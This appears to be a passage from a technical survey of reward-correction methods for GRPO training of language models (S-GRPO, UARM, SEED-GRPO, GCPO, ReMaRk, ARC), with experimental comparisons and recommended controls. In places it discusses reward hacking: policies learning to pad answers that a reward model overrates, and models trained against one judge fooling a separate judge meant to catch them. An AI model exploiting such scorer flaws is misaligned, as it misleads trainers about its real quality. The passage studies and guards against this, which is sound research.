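The slightly lower training score and higher independent score are consistent with the method reducing reward hacking. The weights were also active, typically between 0.7 and 0.9, and the method at times skipped about a tenth of the groups.

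Two further controls would make the result more convincing. STAR-GRPO had access to a second grader during training, and GRPO did not. Training GRPO on the average of the two graders' scores would show whether the second grader's scores are more useful as a weight or as part of the reward. Training STAR-GRPO with every weight fixed at 1 would show how much of the gain comes from its robust centre and limited distances. The comparison also includes no measure of spread over repeated training runs.

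### When the reward model is confidently wrong

UARM depends on the reward model giving a wide interval when its score is wrong. Suppose the training data contained many long, heavily formatted answers with high ratings. The model may then give the padded answer a score of 20.0 and a narrow interval. If its error variance is 1, like the other three answers', UARM gives it an advantage of +1.64, almost the same as GRPO's +1.66. The pinball loss does not force the predicted quantiles to spread out on an unfamiliar answer, since it is computed only on rated answers. Recalibrating on new ratings would not single out the padded answer either, because the procedure uses the same number of bands for every answer.

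STAR-GRPO lowers the padded answer's weight if the anchor gives it a low score, even if the reward model was confident in its own score. But the anchor's errors have to differ from the reward model's. In the token experiment, both scores came from the same reward model, so comparing them could reveal a translation fault but not a preference for padding. Two different language models may also both favour long answers. Tian and colleagues prove that if an error raises both scores by the same amount, no test based on their difference can do better than guessing. The padded answer would then keep its full weight.

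Limiting the distances, as RoVR-GSPO does, works regardless of confidence. It protects the contrast between the other answers and reduces the largest advantage, from 2.62 to 1.82 in the earlier example. But the wrongly scored answer still has the largest advantage in its group, and if the reward model scores padded answers higher on every prompt, the policy will learn to pad.

Another method lowers the reward itself when the reward model is uncertain. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work that penalises answers on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. In the example of the padded answer with an error variance of 100, subtracting 1.645 error standard deviations from each score would reduce the padded answer's score from 20.0 to about 3.6 and the useful answer's from 8.0 to about 6.4. The useful answer would then rank above the padded one, which none of UARM's weights can do. However,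 this method also penalises every unfamiliar answer, including good ones that the policy has only just discovered, and it does little to correct a wrong score when the reward model is confident.

When all the scorers confidently make the same mistake, detecting it requires information from another source. A trainer can have people rate some of the current policy's highest-scoring answers, where such mistakes will become more common as training goes on. Those ratings are more useful for retraining the reward model than for adjusting the intervals around its scores, because retraining can lower the scores of overrated answers, such as padded ones.

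## Handling prompts that have several meanings or several good answers

Some prompts have several readings or several good answers. A scorer that accepts only one of them will reject good answers, however carefully it applies its reference. The corrections so far don't fit these prompts because they assume that every answer has one true quality, which the scorer measures well or badly.

Prompts like these make a model's answers scatter, but so do questions that the model can't answer. Each cause calls for a different reward:

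| Why the answers differ | Example prompt | What a fair reward does |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | What is the 2,000th prime number? | Passes 17,389 and nothing else |
| The prompt has several readings | Who won the World Cup in 2023? | Passes the right winner for any sport, or a question about which sport the user means |
| Several answers are good | Which quiet science-fiction films are like *Arrival*? | Credits every film that fits |

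Suppose a model answers the World Cup question eight times. Four answers name Spain (women's football), two South Africa (rugby), one Australia (cricket) and one Germany (basketball). If the checker's reference is South Africa, GRPO gives those two answers an advantage of $+1.73$ and the other six $-0.58$, although all eight are right about some sport. A fair reward would pass all eight. The group would then have equal rewards and no effect on training, which is correct unless the trainer wants the model to name the sport or ask about it, in which case the reward has to include that preference.

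### Semantic entropy and SEED-GRPO

Semantic entropy measures how widely a group's answers scatter over distinct meanings. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEED-GRPO*, take the measure from work on detecting hallucinations and use it to give scattered groups less weight. They argue that a model which keeps changing its answer is probably working beyond its ability, so a large update could fit noise in the reward. SEED-GRPO starts from Dr. GRPO's advantages, which omit the division by the standard deviation, and adds these steps:

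1. Put answers with the same meaning into one cluster. For mathematics, this means answers with the same final result, however different the working.
2. Compute the entropy $H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of cluster $k$, estimated here by its share of the group.
3. Divide $H$ by $\log G$, its value when all $G$ answers differ. The ratio lies between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply every advantage in the group by a weight that falls as the ratio rises.

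The World Cup group has clusters of 4, 2, 1 and 1, with shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Its entropy is

$$0.5\log 2+0.25\log 4+2\times0.125\log 8=1.21,$$

and dividing by $\log 8=2.08$ gives a ratio of 0.58.

The estimate printed in *SEED-GRPO* differs from this standard entropy because it averages $-\log p_k$ over the clusters without weighting them by size. With the same shares, it gives 1.56 for the example, a ratio of 0.75. It also scores a group split 7 to 1 higher than one split 4 to 4 (1.11 against 0.69), even though the second group is more evenly divided. The standard entropies are 0.38 and 0.69.

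By default, the weight is linear with a sensitivity of $\alpha=0.02$. If "linear" means $1-\alpha H/\log G$, the example group would get a weight of $1-0.02\times0.58=0.988$. Even a group of eight answers that all differ would keep 98% of its update. At full strength ($\alpha=1$), the example group would keep 42%.

#### What the experiments show

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on 8,500 of the harder MATH problems and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

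| Model and group size | Dr. GRPO | SEED-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 8 answers | 42.1% | 43.5% |
| 7B, 8 answers | 51.4% | 56.6% |
| 7B, 16 answers | not reported | 58.2% |

The SEED-GRPO figures are its best results. The paper reports a mean of 54.7% and a standard deviation of 2.0 over three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model with eight answers, although the five benchmark means it lists average 54.1%. SEED-GRPO reached 64.0% when starting from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, but there is no Dr. GRPO run from that model to compare it with.

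Longer training may explain much of SEED-GRPO's lead over Dr. GRPO. The SEED-GRPO run that scored 56.6% trained for 928 steps, while the Dr. GRPO run trained for 400. After 384 steps, SEED-GRPO solved 40.0% of AIME problems and 81.4% of MATH500 problems, compared with 43.3% and 80.0% for Dr. GRPO. The AIME difference is one problem out of 30.

Another reason for doubt is that $\alpha$ hardly changes the weights. The average rose from 52.7% to 56.6% when $\alpha$ went from 0.01 to 0.02, then fell to 54.6% at 0.03, but under the linear formula neither step changes any group's weight by more than 0.01. Swings of two to four points are more likely to be chance differences between runs, given the standard deviation of 2.0. The results therefore don't show whether entropy weighting works, because the tested method hardly applies it.

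### Why scatter is a poor guide to reliability

A stronger weight would still have a more basic problem, because the entropy depends only on the cluster sizes. Eight answers split 4, 2, 1 and 1 have the same entropy whether they are guesses at a prime number, World Cup winners in four sports or four suitable films. In the World Cup group the rewards are wrong, so a lower weight limits the damage. In the prime-number group the rewards are exact, so a lower weight slows learning that the model needs. A trainer needs information from outside the group to distinguish these two cases. If several people answer the prompt independently and also disagree, the disagreement probably comes from the prompt rather than the model.

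Agreement doesn't guarantee quality either. If all eight answers reach the same wrong conclusion, their entropy is zero, so entropy weighting gives the group full weight. An accurate checker fails all eight, so their advantages are all zero, but a reward model will still give them slightly different scores for length or layout. Since the content is the same, the reliability of those scores is close to zero.

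When the checker is accurate, entropy weighting does the most harm on hard prompts. In *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured a rank correlation between semantic entropy and success rate of $-0.73$ on MATH and $-0.44$ on OlympiadBench. Entropy weighting therefore partly down-weights hard prompts, whereas rules such as Linear-R favour them. At full strength, it would give zero weight to a group with one correct answer and seven different wrong ones. If the seven wrong answers were identical, the group would keep 82% of its weight.

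One reason for caution with such groups is that a lone pass on a hard prompt is often a checker's mistake. How strong this reason is depends on the checker's error rate, which S-GRPO uses but semantic entropy does not.

### GCPO: adding distance and reward differences

Zhang and colleagues also weight groups by how scattered the answers are, but they criticise entropy as the measure of scatter. They analyse gradient variance, which is how much the update directions of a group's answers differ.

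What they call the anisotropic gap is that entropy ignores how far apart the clusters are. An answer with one slip near the end may push the weights in nearly the same direction as a correct one, while a solution based on a false idea may push them somewhere else entirely. Let $g_k$ be the average gradient for cluster $k$ and $\Delta$ the largest distance between any two of these averages. The variance between clusters is

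$$\frac12\sum_{j,k}p_jp_k\lVert g_j-g_k\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\Delta^2}{2}H.$$

The first inequality treats every disagreement as if it were the largest one. The second loosens the bound further. For clusters of size 4, 2, 1 and 1, the bracket equals 0.66 and the entropy equals 1.21. The bound doesn't include variation inside a cluster, such as between two derivations of the same result.

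The calibration gap arises because entropy does not depend on the rewards. The group in the example has an entropy of 1.21 whether or not any of its clusters is correct. Yet if the largest cluster is correct, half the answers pass and the group is as informative as a group of eight can be, while if no cluster is correct, the group contributes nothing.

#### How the weights work

Their method, GCPO (geometric-aware calibrated policy optimisation), multiplies GRPO's advantages by one factor for distance in meaning and another for differences in reward. For the distance factor, a small language model turns each answer into a vector, and the trainer chooses between two measures. Cosine dispersion averages the distance over all pairs of answers,

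$$\mathrm{CD}=\frac1{G^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the vector for answer $i$ and each distance is capped at 1. Barycentric transport, BoT, first clusters the answers by meaning and then averages how far each cluster's centre lies from the overall centre. This makes it less sensitive to rewording within a cluster. The distance factor is $1-a\,\mathrm{CD}^2$ or $1-a\,\mathrm{BoT}^2$, with $a=0.6/\log G$.

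The reward factor is $1+a\,\mathrm{RD}$, where the reward dispersion RD is the total distance of the rewards from their mean, divided by its largest possible value. For right/wrong rewards and an even group size, RD equals $4\sigma^2$, so the factor restores a little of the emphasis on evenly split groups that GRPO loses when it divides by $\sigma$. With 16 answers, the factor is 1.05 if one is correct and 1.22 if eight are.

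Reward dispersion, like any measure of raw spread, also rises when the scores are noisy. Zhang and colleagues reply that the distance factor lowers the weight of inconsistent groups and that the amplification has a limit. The limit helps, but if eight answers mean the same thing and a reward model scores them erratically, the distance factor stays near 1 while the reward factor rises, so the method amplifies noise.

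#### Comparison with entropy weights

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained with 16 answers per prompt on three question-answering datasets: NarrativeQA (stories), Qasper (scientific papers) and HotpotQA (facts from several documents). The reward was the word overlap with reference answers. The table gives final overlap scores (F1), with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | NarrativeQA | Qasper | HotpotQA |
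|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.0 ± 1.0 | 20.5 ± 1.4 | 50.0 ± 2.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 72.2 ± 0.4 | 22.2 ± 0.5 | 57.3 ± 1.3 |
| Kernel entropy | 72.4 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 0.3 | 57.6 ± 0.9 |
| GCPO with CD | 73.3 ± 0.3 | 24.3 ± 0.2 | 60.0 ± 0.7 |
| GCPO with BoT | 73.8 ± 0.1 | 24.4 ± 0.6 | 60.8 ± 1.1 |

Kernel entropy replaces semantic entropy's clusters with graded similarity between answers. GCPO did best throughout, but the title *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* overstates the weakness of semantic entropy, which alone achieved roughly three quarters of GCPO's gain on NarrativeQA and two thirds on HotpotQA. GCPO also adds the reward factor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of graded similarity. The reward factor alone was competitive on NarrativeQA, though weaker than the full method.

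GCPO with BoT scored 10.8 points above GRPO on HotpotQA, but it is hard to see how the weights could produce gains this large, because the BoT factor cannot fall below 0.95 with 16 answers. The spread between runs is small, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains. A run that assigned the same weights to groups at random would show whether it matters which groups get them.

The mathematics results are less favourable. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GCPO with CD reached 74.7% on MATH500 and 38.2% on OlympiadBench, compared with 68.5% and 36.3% for semantic entropy. SEED-GRPO's published scores are higher than both, at 75.4% and 41.3%. For the semantic entropy baseline, Zhang and colleagues implemented only SEED-GRPO's entropy mechanism, not its whole training procedure. The baseline's MATH500 score is about seven points below the published one, which suggests that much of SEED-GRPO's performance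 comes from the rest of that procedure.

The paper's supporting measurements have a similar limit. Gradient variance had a rank correlation of 0.61 with BoT and 0.41 with semantic entropy on MATH, but 0.15 and 0.17 on OlympiadBench. Predicting gradient variance well also doesn't settle what to do about it, since the paper says this variance reflects both instability and useful variety.

### ReMaRk: scoring against every good answer

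When the reward accepts one good answer and rejects others, the direct remedy is to change the reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues did this for a recommender trained on Reddit threads where people ask for film suggestions. A request gets replies from 5.3 people on average, and 88% of the suggested titles are each named by only one person.

They started from a method called Rank-GRPO. For each request, the model writes eight lists of 20 titles. The trainer draws one person's reply as the reference and gives a title a reward of 1 if that person named it. It then computes advantages separately for each position, comparing the eight titles in first place with one another, then the eight in second place, and so on.

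The same list can score well or badly depending on which reply is drawn for comparison. In one of the paper's examples, a list contains films A to E, and five people reply with {A}, {B, F}, {G}, {A, C} and {H}. The list scores one hit against the first reply, two against the fourth and none against the third. It scores three against all five replies combined.

On the main film dataset, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of the comparisons, all eight lists got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those comparisons. Scoring against all replies would have cut that figure to 12%.

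This is random reward error, because the draw doesn't depend on the lists. It averages out over many steps, but not over the lists in a group, since they all share the same reply. Larger groups therefore don't solve the problem. Rank-GRPO with 16 lists per request still finished about two points behind Li and colleagues' method with eight.

#### Averaging over the replies

The obvious fix is to give each title the share of people who named it. If the divisor in the advantage doesn't depend on the group's own rewards, this leaves the expected update unchanged and removes the noise of the draw:

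$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{one reply})=\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{one reply}\mid\text{request, lists})\big].$$

The variances are for the whole update. The last term comes only from drawing one reply, and averaging over the replies eliminates it.

GRPO usually divides by the group's own standard deviation, which breaks the condition. As in the earlier example, a title that one person in 40 named can get the same advantage as one that all 40 named. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged rewards and per-group division made training diverge after about 850 steps. That run lacked the controls on list length used in the main experiments.

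ReMaRk avoids fractional rewards by giving a title a reward of 1 if anyone named it, so the bounded scaling of right/wrong rewards applies. Unlike averaging, this rule changes the goal of training, because a title that one person named counts as much as one that everybody named. ReMaRk also draws every request equally often, whereas Rank-GRPO draws requests with many replies more often.

With the length controls, the two rewards differed by only 0.08 points on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with a margin of error of about 0.4 over three seeds. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to pooling the replies, not to how they were combined. Per-group division did better than batch scaling with averaged rewards by 0.6 points in a single comparison, possibly because pooling had already removed most of the noise that the division would have magnified. Batch scaling is still the safer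 default for averaged grades, but this result is evidence against always using it.

#### Faster training, with a similar end point

Li and colleagues measured recall, the share of the titles people named that the model included in its list of 20. In ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk matched Rank-GRPO's validation recall after 2,000 steps in 25% to 53% as many steps. At 2,000 steps, ReMaRk's recall on test data was 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points higher. With the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, recall was 25.1% for ReMaRk and 23.6% for Rank-GRPO.

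ReMaRk's lead over Rank-GRPO shrank in longer runs. When both methods were trained until neither improved, ReMaRk was never significantly behind, and in four of seven pairs it matched Rank-GRPO's best result with 18% to 63% of the computing time. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the final difference was only 0.08 points. One would expect this pattern from removing random error.

A further experiment strengthens the link to noise. Under batch scaling, Li and colleagues averaged the reward over one, two, four or all of the replies. Validation recall rose in step with the share of noise removed, by 1.4 points in total. Few of the weighting methods have comparable evidence that they work for the reason given. But the rise disappeared under per-group division, which ReMaRk uses, so this result doesn't fully explain ReMaRk.

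Crediting every suggestion could also reward poor ones. To test for this, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compare lists without access to the human replies. The two judges chose ReMaRk's lists in 56% and 58% of pairs for the 9-billion-parameter models, and rated the 4-billion-parameter models' lists about equal after long training. So the higher recall did not come with worse lists.

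Pooling also helped outside recommendation. On ProtoQA, a set of everyday questions, each answered by about 100 people, it raised recall by 3.7 points after 250 training steps. With longer training, the method that used one person's answers at a time caught up.

The method needs several references per prompt. As Li and colleagues point out, a request with only one reference reply gets the same reward as before, and 41% of the film requests have only one. A trainer could collect more answers, adding a reference for each reading of an ambiguous question. With all four winners on the list, every answer in the World Cup group gets the same reward, so correct answers are no longer penalised.

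### ARC: comparing answers that follow the same strategy

Adding more reference answers doesn't help when good responses follow different strategies. For the World Cup question, an assistant could name a winner or ask which sport the user means. A reward model may prefer one strategy regardless of quality, and that preference then affects GRPO's comparison of the answers. In *ARC*, Tong, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this a reward fairness problem and propose comparing only answers that follow the same strategy.

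Suppose a reward model scores direct answers two points higher than equally good clarifying questions. A group has four direct answers scoring 8, 8, 7 and 7, and four clarifying questions scoring 6, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6.5.

| Response | Reward | Advantage in one group | Advantage within its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better direct answers | 8 | +1.34 | +1 |
| Weaker direct answers | 7 | +0.45 | −1 |
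| Better clarifying questions | 6 | −0.45 | +1 |
| Weaker clarifying questions | 5 | −1.34 | −1 |

When direct answers and clarifying questions are compared in a single group, GRPO encourages even the weaker direct answers and discourages even the better questions. Comparing each response only with others that use the same strategy reverses both effects. The reward's bias towards direct answers is a systematic error, so lower weights can't remove it. Subtracting the mean within each strategy cancels it, because all the responses being compared share the same bias.

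Tong and colleagues describe the same effect with variances. If a reward is the average for its strategy plus independent variation within the strategy, the variance of an undivided advantage falls from

$$(\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\sigma_{\text{within}}^2)\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sigma_{\text{within}}^2\Big(1-\frac1G\Big).$$

This assumes that the model always follows its assigned strategy.

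ARC assigns each training prompt a strategy before sampling answers, instead of sorting finished answers into strategies. It adds the strategy to the prompt as an instruction, for example to ask for missing information first, and samples the whole group under that instruction. The four strategies are answering directly, asking for clarification, confirming the user's intention before an irreversible action, and reporting progress while using tools. Two language models choose a plausible strategy for each prompt, and human annotators settle the difficult disagreements. The trained model gets no such instruction when people use it.

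#### Results on tool use

The experiments use Qwen3-8B, trained on 28,900 tool-use examples and tested on τ-bench and τ²-bench, in which an assistant handles simulated customer requests. A second test of the idea uses DAPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within groups.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with ARC | DAPO | DAPO with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ airline | 31.3 | 44.0 | 31.3 | 34.7 |
| τ retail | 40.3 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 41.7 |
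| τ² airline | 36.7 | 48.0 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| τ² retail | 40.6 | 45.6 | 42.1 | 40.6 |
| τ² telecom | 17.8 | 21.1 | 19.4 | 19.6 |

ARC raised GRPO's average over these tests by 8.4 points but DAPO's by only 0.1. If unfair comparisons were the main obstacle, DAPO should have gained much more. The results also don't include how much the scores vary across repeated runs.

The instructions may also help because they indicate during training which strategy suits each request, and the GRPO baseline never gets that information. It would be difficult to give the baseline this information while still mixing strategies within its groups, but assigning ARC's instructions at random would at least show how much their content matters. When Tong and colleagues left out the instruction with a probability of 20%, the τ-bench average fell from 47.0 to 35.0. This shows that results depend heavily on the instructions,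 but not why.

ARC also discards information that a trainer may want. It compares clarifying questions only with other clarifying questions, so the comparison can't teach the model to ask one when asking is better than guessing. The model has to learn that choice from the strategy labels and from earlier training on example conversations. Three quarters of the reinforcement-learning examples carry the progress-update label, so the tests provide little evidence about ambiguous requests. For those requests, a trainer would still need a reward that correctly ranks asking against answering.

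## Choosing a correction and testing that it helps

Each correction suits one kind of fault, and several make other faults worse. For example, giving hard prompts extra weight amplifies a checker's mistakes, and no weighting can supply a missing reference answer. A trainer therefore has to use answers from the model being trained to find out what is wrong with the scores before choosing a correction.

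### Measuring the scorer

1. Sample groups from the current model on a few hundred training prompts of varied difficulty, and score every answer twice.
2. Estimate each group's reliability from the disagreement between the two scores.
3. Plot reliability against success rate.
4. Read the lone successes on hard prompts by hand, along with some of the rejected answers.

If a judge gives identical scores to identical inputs, the second score has to come from a reworded answer or from another judge. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two scores of answer $i$, minus the average difference in its group (GRPO ignores a shift that all answers share). If the two errors are independent and equally large, then

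$$\text{error variance}=\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{2(G-1)},\qquad \text{reliability}=1-\frac{\text{error variance}}{\text{reward variance}},$$

where the reward variance also uses $G-1$. Eight answers give a very rough estimate of the error variance, with a standard error of about 53% for normally distributed errors, so it is better to average it over groups of a similar kind.

The estimate is too favourable when both judges make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites one in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

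A program that compares final answers gives the same score every time, so re-scoring needs a second program or a different configuration. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. Reading the answers on which configurations disagree shows which configuration is wrong. Labelling a sample of answers by hand then gives the false-positive and false-negative rates, and the reliability can be calculated from these with the earlier formula for $\kappa^2$.

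The sample should cover many prompts, with only one or two answers from each. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight answers to one prompt give roughly as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent answers. The measurement also goes out of date. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that one checker caught fell from 68% to 17%.

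The success rate in the plot should come from a separate set of answers, because a group's own pass count already affects its estimated reliability. Random false positives lower reliability most on hard prompts, and random false negatives lower it most on easy ones. Real checkers can depart from this pattern. In one study in the survey, the checker rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Low reliability on hard prompts can therefore come from either kind of error, and the only way to tell which is to read the answers.

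### Matching the correction to the fault

| What the measurements show | What to try first |
|---|---|
| The checker rejects correct answers over format or notation | Repair the matching, or send rejected answers to a second checker |
| The checker passes one recognisable kind of wrong answer | Repair the checker |
| The checker passes scattered wrong answers, and repair costs too much | A noise-aware weight with separate rates for the two kinds of error |
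| Reward-model scores differ little more than scoring error would explain | Scaling by the batch's standard deviation, then a reliability weight |
| The reward model favours one style or strategy | Retrain it, or compare answers within a strategy |
| The prompt has several good answers | More reference answers |
| Scores are accurate, but groups have only two to four answers | A baseline that borrows from other prompts |
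| Scores are accurate, and many solvable prompts remain unsolved | Extra samples or extra weight for hard prompts |

Gupta and Joshi describe a method in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model re-examines only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding only 6% to the time per training step. Replacing the rule-based checker with a language-model judge is riskier. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

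### One batch under five rules

Four groups of eight answers, with all rewards between 0 and 1, show how much the rules disagree:

- **Even split.** A reliable checker passes four answers. The other four give two different wrong results, two answers each.
- **Lone pass.** A doubtful checker passes one answer to a hard problem. The seven failures all differ.
- **Near tie.** A reward model scores eight answers with the same meaning. The scores average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.10, but scoring error alone would produce 0.095, so the reliability is 0.1.
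- **Many meanings.** This is the World Cup question from earlier. All eight answers are right about some sport, but the checker's only reference accepts two of them.

The table gives the root-mean-square advantage in each group, relative to the evenly split group under the same rule.

| Rule | Even split | Lone pass | Near tie | Many meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Batch scaling or no division | 1 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
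| Difficulty weight (HA-DW) | 1 | 1.38 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Noise-aware weight (S-GRPO or UARM) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Entropy weight (SEED-GRPO at full strength) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The HA-DW row uses an assumed running success rate of 0.5. The noise-aware row uses S-GRPO with a 10% error rate for the three checked groups, and UARM with the correct error variance for the near tie. A shrunken baseline such as EBPO's has no row because it leaves the comparison within each group unchanged.

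For the near tie, batch scaling gives the lowest weight, but only because the scores happen to lie close together. For the question with many meanings, every rule gives a weight of at least 0.72, although the right weight is zero. Correcting that group requires adding the missing references rather than changing its weight.

### Deciding how much a lone success should count

The rules differ most in how they treat the lone passing answer. Its advantage is 3.85 times that of a correct answer in the evenly split group under HA-DW, 2.65 times under GRPO and 1.39 times under S-GRPO. HA-DW makes good use of a genuine pass, which is rare evidence of how to solve a hard problem, but S-GRPO does less damage if the checker passed the answer by mistake.

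The choice between them depends on the share $\phi$ of lone passes that are wrong. If the mistakes are random, a group whose only pass is false provides no useful signal, because the checker passed one wrong answer out of eight at random. Its update averages to zero over many such groups but still adds noise. The useful signal from lone passes is then $1-\phi$ times what a perfect checker would give, with about the same noise. The weight that yields the most progress for a given amount of noise shrinks by the same factor.

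If HA-DW's weight of 1.38 is right for a perfect checker, the best weight falls as more lone passes are false, reaching GRPO's weight at 28%, batch scaling's at 52% and S-GRPO's at 62%. These thresholds are rough, because the right starting weight depends on how much the trainer cares about hard problems.

The same hand-checking can test the error rate that S-GRPO assumes. If one answer in a group of eight passes, the pass rate is 12.5%. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the formula implies that correct answers account for only 2.8 of those 12.5 percentage points, so 78% of such passes should be false. If hand-checking finds that only 20% are false, the assumed error rate is too high for these prompts.

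A checker that is accurate overall can still produce many false passes on hard problems, so its accuracy can't replace this reading. For example, if a checker passes one wrong answer in 200 and every correct one, a third of its passes are false on problems that the model solves 1% of the time. Reading thirty lone passes from different prompts gives an estimate of the false share with a standard error of at most nine points, enough to tell 10% from 50%. The seven rejected answers in each group are also worth rechecking, because if the checker failed some correct ones, the group had more than one success. If the false passes exploit the same flaw in the checker, the trainer should repair it before giving these groups any weight.

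### Controls that separate the weight from its side effects

A method that lowers the weight of some groups also shrinks the average step. In the batch above, the noise-aware weights before rescaling are 0.80, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.72. If the four gradients are equally large and point in unrelated directions, the batch gradient is 60% as large as it would be under GRPO. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that entropy weights weaken the average gradient, because they damp groups with scattered answers, which often have the most varied rewards.

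The comparison run should be plain GRPO with the same update size as the corrected run. Multiplying every advantage by 0.6 won't achieve this with Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor. A better method is to log how far the model's weights move per step in both runs and adjust GRPO's learning rate until the distances match. In the F-GRPO experiments on mathematics, a control of this kind reproduced most of the gain.

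A second control computes the weights as usual but shuffles them among the groups in each batch. This preserves the weights' average and spread, but they no longer indicate which groups are reliable. If the gain remains, reliability did not cause it. Shuffling only among groups with the same number of correct answers is a stricter test, because it preserves any emphasis on hard or easy prompts. This stricter shuffle has no effect on S-GRPO, whose weights depend only on the number of correct answers, but it is useful for methods such as UARM and STAR-GRPO, whose weights are meant to reflect more than a group's difficulty.

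Repeating training runs matters as much as the choice of control. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that one question can move accuracy on AIME 2024 or AMC 2023 by more than three points, and that changing the random seed often moves results by ten points or more. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.0 points, as in the SEED-GRPO runs, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.6 points. A two-point gain would need eight runs per method to reach two standard errors.

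The final comparison needs a trusted reward, meaning a score that training never uses and that the trainer has good reason to believe, such as hidden tests or human ratings. Even a strong judge may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were trained against a reasoning judge and also fooled the separate judge meant to catch them, with a win rate of 89.6% on creative writing. They recommend reporting the trusted reward next to the training reward, reporting both the final and the best checkpoint, and testing more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

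### Why a rising benchmark score is weak evidence

Some models improve on benchmarks even when the reward contains no information. In the main experiment of *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and a coin toss decided whether each answer got a reward of 1 or 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, which started at 49.4%, rose by 21.4 points. Other rewards gave these gains in percentage points:

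| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Answers matching a wrong label | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the correct reward did clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained with the uninformative rewards.

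The paper traces much of the gain to something the model already did. Before training, 65% of the model's answers included Python code that it could not run, and these answers were far more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

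It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen this habit. A coin toss gives correct and incorrect answers the same average advantage, zero, so the first gradient step on a batch also averages to zero. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which affects later steps on the same batch. Clipping usually limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to 1.2, so a token at 50% can rise to 60% before clipping stops it, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Clipping therefore allows larger increases in probability for behaviour that is already common.

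Oertell, Zhan and colleagues responded by comparing four algorithms, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with each. Under random rewards, accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, which uses a leave-one-out baseline, and REBEL, which fits the policy update by regression. Both methods follow the true policy gradient, and they improved accuracy only when rewards were correct. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a toy problem with two equally good choices, GRPO drifted towards the one more likely at the start, while the basic policy gradient showed no such tendency. Oertell and colleagues attribute these effects to shortcuts in PPO and GRPO such as clipping and normalisation.

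A later test casts doubt on clipping as the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-reward training several times with the original settings. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping, and it fell in some runs that used clipping. Without clipping, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

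The formula Chen and colleagues give for lost credit doesn't explain why strong models gain from random rewards. They suggest that these models gain because random rewards take less credit away from their correct answers. But with $n_c$ correct answers in a group of $G$, the expected loss is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, which is exactly the credit a perfect checker would have given those answers. The loss is smaller in groups with mostly correct answers only because there is less credit to lose.

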